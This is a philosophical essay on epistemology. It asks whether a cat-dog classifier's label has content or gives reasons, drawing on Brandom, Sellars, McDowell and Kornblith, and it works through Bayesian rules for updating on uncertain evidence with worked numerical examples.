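A reader commenting on the forum dialogue proposes a practical test for the difference between "horse" and "horse or cow at night". If someone who sees a shape in the dark confidently expects a flashlight to reveal a horse, and it reveals a cow, she was wrong. If she thought each animal was equally likely, "horse or cow" accurately described her thought. This test can't be applied to the cat-dog classifier, because the classifier doesn't predict what another photograph would show. Its label leads to further expectations only if a person forms them.

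### Parrots, thermometers and reasons

Some philosophers think a report has content only because of these further connections. In *The Centrality of Sellars’ Two-Ply Account of Observation*, Brandom imagines a parrot trained to squawk "That's red" in exactly the circumstances in which a person would report seeing red. The parrot and the person share what he calls a reliable differential responsive disposition, meaning a dependable tendency to respond to different things in different ways. Thermometers have such tendencies too, and so does iron, which rusts in some environments and not in others.

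In Brandom's account of observation, which he attributes to Wilfrid Sellars, this disposition is one of two requirements. The person must also understand what she is reporting. If she understands "red", she knows that red things are coloured, that scarlet things are red, and that nothing can be red and green all over. When she reports that something is red, she commits herself to the consequences, and others can ask her to justify the report. Brandom calls this a move in the game of giving and asking for reasons. The parrot makes no such move, even if its squawks are accurate. Nor does a toddler in another of Brandom's examples, who announces that the house is on fire. The toddler's seven-year-old sister could make a claim with the same words, because she knows that smoke would be evidence of a fire and that the family should get out if there is one.

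If only something with a place in this game can be a reason, then the label "dog" isn't a reason for anything for the cat-dog classifier, which doesn't connect "dog" with "mammal" or treat it as incompatible with "fox". A language model is less like a parrot, since it can at least produce sentences that state these connections. Brandom objects that extreme reliabilists overlook the need for such connections. He agrees that a person can sometimes know something without being able to defend it, but denies that there could be beliefs at all if nobody ever gave reasons.

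The user can still rely on the program. Brandom himself says that the parrot's noise may mean something to us, since we can make inferences from it as we do from measuring instruments. The user can reason that the program returned "dog", that it usually does so for dogs and seldom for anything else around here, and that the animal is therefore probably a dog. All three statements are hers and have content. But she can't treat the program as a witness who has considered the alternatives and is prepared to answer for the claim.

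### Knowing one's own reliability

In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), Sellars argued that "This is green" expresses knowledge only if such reports are a reliable sign of green things in standard conditions and the speaker knows that they are. Critics saw the start of a regress, because she could apparently learn that they are reliable only by having seen earlier that her reports matched the colours of things. Sellars replied that those earlier reports didn't have to be knowledge when she made them, and that now that she has the concepts, she can remember them and use them as evidence that her reports are reliable.

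Brandom drops the requirement that the speaker know she is reliable. His favourite example is the chicken-sexer, who sorts newly hatched chicks by sex. *McDowell and Brandom on Observational Knowledge* (Čukljević 2021) discusses a version in which the sorters know neither what they are responding to nor whether they usually get it right. Brandom thinks they can still know that a chick is male. Someone who knows a sorter's record can accept the inference from "she believes it is male" to "it is male", and so treat her as entitled to the belief. But the sorter must already understand what it is for a chick to be male, so a machine that sorts just as well wouldn't know anything.

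The user of the cat-dog classifier is like the person who knows the sorter's record. Her inference from "the program returned 'dog'" to "it is a dog" is good at the shelter but bad in the wood, where there are foxes. Brandom thinks people, not nature, choose the set of cases against which they assess such an inference, as in his discussion of the barn facades. He also thinks many beliefs are justified by default until someone gives a good reason to doubt them. A shelter worker may therefore accept the label until a colleague mentions that a fox got in last night.

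McDowell objects that the chicken-sexer's knowledge isn't observational. For Brandom, knowledge is inferential only if the person actually reached it by reasoning, which the chicken-sexer didn't. McDowell thinks that how the person reached it is a matter of psychology, and that knowledge is inferential if justifying it would require an inference, as it does here. Čukljević suggests Brandom could reply that someone need only be able to assess the chicken-sexer's reliability, not actually do so. But he concedes that McDowell might still insist that an inference is involved somewhere. The same question arises for an experienced shelter worker who sees the classifier's label "dog" and believes it without reasoning. Under either definition, her belief is unjustified if the inference from the label is bad, so the dispute doesn't affect what she should believe in a wood full of foxes.

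### Davidson and McDowell on experience

If a label can't be a reason for belief without content, can the way the fox looks to the user be one? In *A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge* (1983), Davidson argued that only a belief can be a reason for another belief. He held that sensations cause beliefs but don't justify them, because a sensation has no content that could support a conclusion. On his view, when the woman looks at the photograph, a visual sensation makes her believe the animal has pointed ears, and only this belief can count for or against its being a dog.

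In *Mind and World* (1994), McDowell argued that this would leave our beliefs out of touch with the world they are about. If experience only causes beliefs, it can give us an excuse for them but not a justification. If a tornado drops someone in a place they are forbidden to enter, they have an excuse for being there, but they weren't justified in going. McDowell proposed that experience already has conceptual content. When the woman looks at the photograph, she sees that the ears are pointed, and she can then believe that same thing and give it as her reason.

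Both views allow that a causal process can be evidence for somebody who knows about it. For Davidson, the user's belief that the screen shows "dog" can support her belief about the animal, given her other beliefs about the program. For McDowell, she sees that the screen shows "dog". In both cases the label is something she has beliefs about, like a footprint. Their disagreement matters more when she looks at the animal directly, because McDowell can then count what she sees as a reason without her first forming a separate belief.

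### Animals and fine-grained experience

Hilary Kornblith thinks that philosophers in Sellars's tradition set the requirements for belief too high. In *Knowledge and Its Place in Nature* (2002), he points to research on animals such as the piping plover, a shorebird that nests on the ground. When a predator approaches, the parent may drag a wing as if it were broken and lead the predator away from the nest. It watches the predator and changes its behaviour if the predator doesn't follow. Biologists explain this by supposing that the bird has information about where the predator is and what it is doing. Kornblith calls such states beliefs, and he counts them as knowledge when they are true and a reliable process produced them, even though the plover gives no one reasons for them.

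He also doubts that giving reasons makes people more reliable. Psychologists have found that people confidently explain their judgements with reasons that played no part in forming them. Someone might explain at length why an animal in a photograph must be a dog, and become more certain without becoming more accurate.

Brandom allows that animals have informational states that resemble beliefs, which he marks with an asterisk as "beliefs*". He says a reliabilist account of the corresponding "knowledge*" is the only one available. Kornblith could fairly ask what the asterisk adds if beliefs* already explain what the plover does. But his reply doesn't show that the cat-dog classifier has beliefs. The plover's information about the intruder affects where it walks, when it looks back and whether it tries again, while the classifier's label affects nothing else in the program. Kornblith's argument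 does count against the claim that a state can't support a belief unless its owner can defend it.

Defenders of non-conceptual content take a middle position. They hold that a creature's state can represent the world, rightly or wrongly, even if the creature lacks the concepts needed to describe what the state represents. Gareth Evans observed in 1982 that people can see many more shades of colour than they have concepts for. McDowell answered that someone who sees an unnamed shade can still think of it as "that shade". This answer may work for adults, but it is harder to apply to honeybees. On Millikan's theory, a honeybee's dance represents the direction and distance of nectar, although bees presumably have no concept of distance.

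Such states might also give reasons. Suppose the woman's experience represents the exact outline of the fox's ears, which she couldn't put into words. The experience is correct only if the ears have that outline, and ears with that outline are pointed, so the experience supports the belief that they are pointed. This support comes from what would make the experience correct, so she doesn't need to be able to state a premise. McDowell would object that she can believe something for a reason only if she recognises the reason. His opponents would deny this, as Kornblith does.

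If they are right, a state needs less to have content than Brandom thinks, but having such content doesn't enable a creature to find its own mistakes. The frog's inner state is false of a speck of dirt, yet the frog will snap at the next speck just as readily. Similarly, a classifier whose label meant "dog" in this sense would be wrong whenever it applied the label to a fox, and would still apply it to the next fox.

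### What content would add for the fox

A person who believes that an animal is a dog also expects it to have ears of a certain shape, move in certain ways and perhaps wear a collar. If the camera took several pictures in a row, she may notice that the animal is too small and light-footed, that its ears are too large for its head, and that its tail is a thick brush with a white tip. These features don't fit her belief, so she has grounds to give it up. She can do this even if she has never heard of foxes, by concluding that the animal is either a very odd dog or not a dog.

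The conflict can be strong evidence. In the earlier case, a tenth of the animals are unfamiliar, the classifier labels all of them "dog", and cats and dogs are equally common. After the report, the woman has a credence of 0.78 that the animal is a dog and 0.18 that it is unfamiliar. Suppose that the unfamiliar animals are all foxes, and that a white-tipped tail appears in 70 per cent of fox photographs and 2 per cent of photographs of dogs or cats. If the tail doesn't affect the label among animals of the same kind, seeing it lowers her credence in "dog" to about 0.11 and raises her credence in "fox" to about 0.89.

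Sellars described how people come to use such grounds before they commit themselves. In his story, which Brandom retells, John works in a tie shop and can reliably tell green ties from blue ones. Then the shop installs electric lights, and he finds that ties he calls green indoors are often blue in daylight. He is still inclined to say "It's green", but he knows that he can misjudge colors under the lights, so he learns to say "It looks green" instead. On Sellars's account, John shows his inclination by saying this, but he neither reports it nor claims that the tie is green.

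Like John, the user in the wood can hold back, but she still reports that the program labels the animal "dog". She needn't add that it is a dog, because she knows there are foxes about. John could find out about his errors by carrying a tie outside, asking other people and relying on what he knew about whether ties change colour. The two-label classifier has no comparable way to find its errors. An OOD detector can withhold the label, but only because a score crossed a threshold, and it would do the same for a blurred dog.

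Engineers could build some of these checks into a program. One network might estimate the animal's size, others might classify its ears and tail, and a rule could reject the label "dog" when the results don't fit together. It's doubtful that such a program would have content in Brandom's sense, since it still couldn't be answerable for a claim, but it might catch more foxes than the original classifier. Like the detectors, though, each part would need testing on unfamiliar animals. If the engineers trained the tail classifier only on cats and dogs, it might label a fox's tail "fluffy dog tail", and the rule wouldn't reject the label "dog".

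## Can beliefs be updated on a signal whose content cannot be stated?

Bayesian updating, as described earlier, starts from a proposition E that someone learns and becomes certain of, such as that the program returned "dog":

new P(A) = old P(A | E)

The rule is called conditionalization, and it suits a label on a screen because the woman can easily state what she read.

A glimpse is harder to handle. Suppose she glimpses the photograph on a dim screen, and something about the shape makes a dog seem more likely. She hasn't learned that the animal is a dog, because she isn't certain of it. *Imaginary Foundations* (Schwarz 2018) gives the example of seeing rain through a window, an experience that can't rule out a film set or even a stream of vodka in the street. Some philosophers reply that E describes how things appear to her, but people can be wrong about that too. If she can update without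 any E, she might also be able to use a classifier's output knowing only its reliability statistics.

### Jeffrey's rule

In 1965, Richard Jeffrey proposed that an experience can change some credences directly without making anything certain. In his example, someone glimpses a tablecloth in poor light and comes to have a credence of 0.6 that it is green and 0.4 that it is blue. To apply his rule, she lists possibilities E_1, …, E_n, of which exactly one is true, and lets x_i be her new credence in E_i. Then

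new P(A) = Σ_i old P(A | E_i) × x_i

Suppose the glimpse raises a shelter worker's credence in "dog" from 0.5 to 0.8 and lowers her credence in "cat" to 0.2. She thinks that 90 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats have microchips. Her credence that this animal has one rises from 0.55 to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.76. Her estimates of 90 and 20 per cent stay the same, which is called rigidity. Ordinary conditionalization is the special case in which one category gets credence 1 and the rest get 0.

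The rule doesn't explain why the glimpse should lead to 0.8. Rudolf Carnap raised this "input problem" in letters to Jeffrey in 1957, and Schwarz reports that Jeffrey never solved it. Jeffrey thought the new credences came from psychological processes that are neither rational nor irrational. Weisberg objects in *Commutativity or Holism?* that someone whose confidence in Marxism rises when she smells strawberries is surely doing something wrong. He also points out that the rule permits any change of opinion unless the inputs are restricted, because a person can list every possibility separately and choose a new credence for each.

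Using a classifier's softmax values as the x's would erase what she already knows. At the shelter with nine dogs to every cat, softmax values of 0.5 and 0.5 would lower her credence in "dog" from 0.9 to 0.5, even though the program's output favoured neither animal. Because the two values sum to 1, they would also leave her with zero credence that the animal is a fox.

She might instead merge the program's figure with her own before applying the rule. Pettigrew and Weisberg study this approach in *Jeffrey Pooling*, using the example of someone with a credence of 40 per cent who reads a columnist with a credence of 80 per cent. They argue that it shouldn't matter which of two columnists she reads first, and that this counts against splitting the difference. If the other columnist's credence is 20 per cent, splitting the difference twice leaves her at 40 per cent if she reads that columnist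 last and 55 per cent if she reads that columnist first. Multiplying odds avoids this because the order of multiplication makes no difference.

### Virtual evidence

Judea Pearl's method of virtual evidence, published in 1988, works by multiplication. Pan, Peng and Ding distinguish it from methods such as Jeffrey's by the form of the input, which is a set of likelihood ratios instead of a set of new probabilities. If λ_i is proportional to the probability of the signal under hypothesis H_i, then

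new P(H_i) = old P(H_i) × λ_i / Σ_j [old P(H_j) × λ_j]

Suppose a colleague has seen the photograph and can't describe it, but tells her that pictures like it come up 19 times as often with dogs as with cats. She can use λ values of 19 and 1, or 0.95 and 0.05, and get the same answer. If she started with even odds, her credence in "dog" becomes 0.95. The worker at the shelter with nine dogs to every cat goes from odds of 9:1 to 171:1, a credence of 0.994. If both women had used 0.95 as the input to Jeffrey's rule, they would have ended at the same credence, 0.95.

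Whether to use Jeffrey's rule or virtual evidence depends on what the number describes. Chan and Darwiche (2003), in *On the Revision of Probabilistic Beliefs Using Uncertain Evidence*, analyse both methods within one framework. Dividing each new credence by the old one always turns a Jeffrey update into virtual evidence. *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* (2022) criticises most earlier comparisons for leaving out when each method is appropriate. The confusion table's figures are likelihoods, so virtual evidence seems to be the clear choice there.

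This is the strongest formal argument that reliability statistics are enough. She can apply the formula to dogs and cats using only the 0.95 and 0.05 in the table's "dog" column, without deciding whether the label means anything.

But the formula requires a λ for every hypothesis she entertains. If she includes the unseen category, she needs q, the chance that the program calls an unfamiliar animal "dog". She can't avoid this by entering 1 as a neutral value, because only the ratios between the λs matter, so what 1 means depends on how she scales the others. Suppose she gives unfamiliar animals a prior of 0.1 and divides the rest equally between cats and dogs. If she writes the table's figures as 19 and 1, a third λ of 1 means that the program calls unfamiliar animals "dog" as often as it does cats, and her credence in "dog" becomes 0.94. If she writes them as 0.95 and 0.05, a third λ of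 1 means that the program calls every unfamiliar animal "dog", and her credence becomes 0.78. Leaving the hypothesis out has the same effect as giving it a prior of zero.

### The same signal twice

Hartry Field used a similar idea in 1978 to answer the input problem. *The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning* explains why an experience can't simply fix the new credences, which should depend on the old ones. Field proposed that it fixes the factor by which the odds change:

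α = [new P(E) / new P(not E)] ÷ [old P(E) / old P(not E)]

This ratio is called a Bayes factor. In 1980, Daniel Garber objected that on this proposal someone could become nearly certain by repeating the same experience. Schwarz describes a person who looks twice at the dim tablecloth from the same spot. If the first look raises her credence in "green" from 0.3 to 0.6, α is 3.5. A second look with the same α would raise it to 0.84, and a third to 0.95, although she would have learned almost nothing after the first.

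The same mistake is easy to make with a classifier. Someone runs the cat-dog program twice on one photograph, gets "dog" both times and treats the results as independent. If the animal must be a cat or a dog, the odds on "dog" rise from 1:1 to 361:1, and her credence goes from 0.95 after one run to 0.997 after two. But the network is deterministic, so once it has returned "dog" for a photograph, a second "dog" has probability 1 whatever the animal is. Her credence should therefore stay at 0.95.

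Different photographs of the same animal can provide new evidence, but they may not help identify foxes. Suppose a tenth of the animals are foxes, the rest are half cats and half dogs, and the program labels every photograph of a fox "dog". Assume also that the results for different photographs of one animal are independent given its kind, which favors repetition. The table gives her credences when the program has labeled every photograph so far "dog".

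| Photographs | Dog | Cat | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.002 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.73 | Almost 0 | 0.27 |
| 30 | 0.49 | Almost 0 | 0.51 |

The second photograph practically rules out a cat. After that, each further "dog" makes a fox slightly more likely, because the program occasionally mislabels a dog but always labels a fox "dog". Real photographs of one animal are less independent than this assumes, so the probabilities would change more slowly. But repetition cannot separate foxes from dogs if both nearly always get the same label.

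To handle repetition correctly, she has to recognise that the second signal is the same as the first. The table of likelihood ratios for a single signal doesn't contain that information.

### Evidence that background beliefs undermine

Weisberg presents a dilemma that affects even a single signal. Many philosophers accept holism, the view that what an experience supports always depends on background beliefs. Many also accept commutativity, the view that the order in which someone gathers the same information shouldn't affect her conclusions, though Weisberg needs this only for some cases. In his example, you see what looks like a red jellybean and notice that the lights are tinted red. Whichever you notice first, your credence that the jellybean is red should end up where it started.

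Jeffrey's rule can't satisfy both requirements here. Carl Wagner proved in 2002 that, under mild conditions, two Jeffrey updates give the same result in either order only if each update has the same Bayes factor whether it comes first or second. If the look of the jellybean comes first and raises your credence that it is red from 0.1 to 0.9, the Bayes factor is 81. The factor must also be 81 if you see the jellybean after noticing the lights, so you would end up 90 per cent confident that it is red despite knowing about them.

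Conditionalization has a similar problem if you always learn the same proposition from an experience, because you then become certain of it whatever else you believe. The problem remains even if the proposition is only "it looks red", because you could have reason to doubt that too. Weisberg imagines a neurology lab phoning to tell you that you are a poor judge of your own colour experiences.

He traces the problem to rigidity, and his reasoning also applies to the classifier. Let F be the claim that the program has no label for unfamiliar animals. Before any label appears, F has no bearing on whether the animal is a dog, so F is equally probable either way. If the woman then uses Jeffrey's rule on "dog" and "not a dog", these conditional probabilities stay the same. F is therefore still irrelevant, and learning it can't lower her credence that the animal is a dog.

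Suppose the program has two versions. The first has only the labels "cat" and "dog" and calls every unfamiliar animal "dog". The second adds the label "other" and gives it to every unfamiliar animal. She thinks each version equally likely, and a tenth of the animals are unfamiliar. If she conditionalizes on the proposition that the program returned "dog", her credence in "dog" becomes 0.855. It should then fall to 0.78 if she learns that she has the two-label version, and rise to 0.95 if she learns that she has the three-label version. If she instead reaches 0.855 by applying Jeffrey's rule to "dog" and "not a dog", her credence will stay at 0.855 whichever version she learns she has.

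Wagner (2011), in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?*, replies that Weisberg applies Jeffrey's rule to a list of possibilities for which rigidity fails. The example supports him, because the probability that the program has only two labels, given that the animal isn't a dog, should rise from 0.5 before the report to 0.84 after it, but rigidity requires it to stay fixed. She needs a longer list that combines kinds of animal with versions of the program. Huber (2014), in *For True Conditionalizers Weisberg's Paradox is a False Alarm*, also denies that the problem threatens people who conditionalize properly. Gallow accepts Weisberg's argument and attributes the problem to the existing rules, which don't cover evidence whose meaning depends on which theory is true. He proposes a holistic rule that reduces to conditionalization when the evidence doesn't depend on theory.

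Wagner and Huber seem right about the label, because she can state what she learned and work out how likely it was under each version. Their advice is harder to follow for a glimpse she can't describe, because to choose the right list she must already know which background facts affect what the glimpse supports. Even with the label, someone who has never considered unfamiliar animals won't think to include in the list whether the program has a label for them.

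### Schwarz's imaginary propositions

Schwarz keeps conditionalization's requirement that some proposition become certain, but that proposition doesn't have to describe the world. He imagines building a robot to look for mushrooms. Its camera produces electrical signals, and different scenes can produce the same signal, as a small cube nearby and a larger one further away might. If the designers fixed the probability of each scene given a signal, every new signal would erase what the robot had learned. So they fix the probability of each signal given a scene and let the robot apply Bayes' rule. This calculation has the same form as updating on virtual evidence.

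He then makes these probabilities part of the robot's own credences, so that it can revise them with experience. The robot now needs credences about its signals, but it needn't know any electrochemistry. Its designers can give each distinct signal an arbitrary tag, such as "A" or "B". When a signal arrives, the robot becomes certain of the matching tag and updates everything else:

new P(A) = old P(A | tag)

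Schwarz calls the tags imaginary propositions, by analogy with imaginary numbers. They needn't be true or false, and they don't rule out any way the world could be. Their probabilities encode how the robot is disposed to change its beliefs when signals arrive. A perceiver needs no words or concepts for the tag, he argues, because conditionalizing isn't drawing a conclusion from premises. He uses this to answer philosophers who argue that only something with conceptual content can support a belief.

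The tags also solve the repetition problem. In Schwarz's example, the robot starts out equally confident that the tablecloth is red, green or blue, with a credence of 1/3 in each. A signal has a probability of 1/4 if the cloth is green and 1/8 if it is red or blue, so one look raises "green" to 1/2 and lowers the others to 1/4. Because the robot recognises the tag and expects to receive it again from the same position, a second look barely changes its credences.

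The woman can treat the label "dog" as a tag. She then becomes certain that the classifier guessed "dog", without having to accept the guess. Schwarz suggests that our own senses may also work in two stages, in which one part of the system makes a single guess about the scene and the rest treats that guess as a signal. That would explain why two equal lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion look unequal even to someone who knows they are equal.

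She still needs q, the probability that an animal from an unseen category gets the tag. She can learn it if someone identifies some of the animals for her. Suppose she starts by treating every value of q from 0 to 1 as equally likely, so that she expects half of all foxes to get the label "dog". If the program then labels the first eight foxes "dog", her estimate for the next one rises to 0.9. The two-label program makes this harder than necessary, because a fox can only get a tag that cats and dogs also get. A robot with direct access to the camera might receive a signal it had never received from a cat or dog. But if its database listed only cats and dogs as possibilities, it would still divide all its credence between them.

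Schwarz accepts that his model doesn't guarantee sensible beliefs. With strange enough priors, a robot could treat the sight of red litmus paper as strong evidence that the paper is blue, or that Johannes Kepler poisoned Tycho Brahe. He considers several possible sources of further constraints. Rationality might include basic norms that nobody can explain further, or a state might count as a belief about red things partly because red things normally cause it. Or perhaps priors should match the actual frequencies with which signals accompany scenes, which would make reliability relevant again.

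### Beddor's reliable priors

Beddor, in *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian*, develops this last possibility. A credence isn't true or false, but it can be more or less accurate. One common measure is the Brier score, which he turns into a measure of accuracy:

accuracy = 1 − (truth value − credence)²

A claim's truth value is 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. A prior's reliability is its average accuracy over all relevantly similar situations. If it rains in half of them, a credence of 0.9 in rain scores 0.99 when it rains and 0.19 when it doesn't, an average of 0.59. A credence of 0.5 averages 0.75. In general, the most reliable credence equals the share of those situations in which the claim is true. Beddor requires a justified prior to be sufficiently reliable, and suggests that the standard is the best score the person can achieve.

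Beddor measures a way of updating by the average accuracy of the credences it produces. Building on a theorem by Hilary Greaves and David Wallace, he shows that someone with the most reliable prior can do no better than to conditionalize on what she learns. The proof assumes that what she learns is true, and that she also learns that she has learned it. Reading a label easily meets these conditions, but a dim glimpse may not, because she may be unable to tell exactly which impression she received. Beddor describes two ways to extend the result to such cases but does not choose between them.

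In the wood, the relevantly similar situations include foxes. With the same mix of animals as in the table above, the reliable prior leads to a credence of 0.78 in "dog" after the report, while someone who ignores foxes ends at 0.95. The first credence is more accurate for the foxes labelled "dog" (0.40 against 0.10), though the difference in average accuracy over all the animals given that label seems small (0.83 against 0.80).

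Beddor's account gives e and q correct values that depend on the world, not on the test. A user who happened to have the right prior could be justified without having checked it. But the account doesn't settle the dispute about which situations count as similar, since Beddor allows either nearby or normal ones. The appeal to what a person can achieve is also awkward, because a user who can think only of cats and dogs might be justified in giving unfamiliar animals a credence of zero. Conditionalization would never raise that credence, so if she later thought of foxes, she would need a separate rule, such as reverse Bayesianism.

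Clifton, in *Reliable credence and the foundations of statistics*, tries to make reliabilism usable by people who don't know the true frequencies. On his view, a credence is justified relative to a chosen set of candidate probability models and a chosen measure of reliability, such as the average or worst error over the set. Suppose the woman has no foxes to test, allows q to be anything from 0 to 1 and uses squared error. Her best estimate is then 0.5, whether she minimizes the worst error or an average that gives every value equal weight. If she allows only values above 0.5, her best estimate is 0.75. Her answer is definite but depends on her choice of candidates, and Clifton accepts this kind of relativity as a consequence of his approach.

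### Defeat and bootstrapping

Beddor also uses conditionalization to explain how new evidence can undermine a reliable belief. His example resembles Alice's red vase, except that the warning is mistaken. Art believes that a sculpture is blue and ignores a curator who tells him that it is white but lit by blue lights. Beddor assumes that Art had a low credence that the sculpture was blue, conditional on a curator telling him this. By keeping a high credence after she tells him, Art fails to conditionalize.

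The diagnosis depends on that assumption. Someone who had always thought curators were liars could ignore the curator and still conditionalize perfectly. Beddor would then have to find the fault in that person's prior. Similarly, a woman in the wood who is certain that every animal is a cat or a dog can consistently ignore a warden's warning that the program can't recognise foxes. Her prior is at fault, because it does badly in a place with foxes.

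Beddor gives a similar explanation of bootstrapping, the mistake Roxanne makes when she uses her fuel gauge's own readings to show that the gauge is reliable. If she conditionalized, her final credence in the gauge's reliability would equal her earlier credence in it given the readings alone. Her beliefs about the tank come from those readings, so she can't use these beliefs as additional evidence.

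The classifier's readings alone may provide little evidence of its reliability. Suppose a user isn't sure whether her program is right 95 per cent of the time or picks labels by tossing a coin. If every animal is a cat or a dog and she knows that they are equally common, the program returns "dog" half the time on either hypothesis. For a series of different animals, any sequence of labels is therefore equally probable on both, and her credence that the program is reliable shouldn't change. At the shelter with nine dogs to every cat, an accurate program would return "dog" for 86 per cent of the animals, so a long run of labels, combined with her independent knowledge of the mix, can help her tell it from a coin.

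A run of labels might even contain a hint of unfamiliar animals. If a tenth of the animals in the wood are foxes that the program calls "dog", and cats and dogs are equally common, it will return "dog" for 55 per cent of the photographs instead of 50. A user who knew that cats and dogs were equally common might notice the surplus after several hundred photographs, but one who didn't could explain it just as well by supposing that there were no foxes and that 56 per cent of the animals were dogs.
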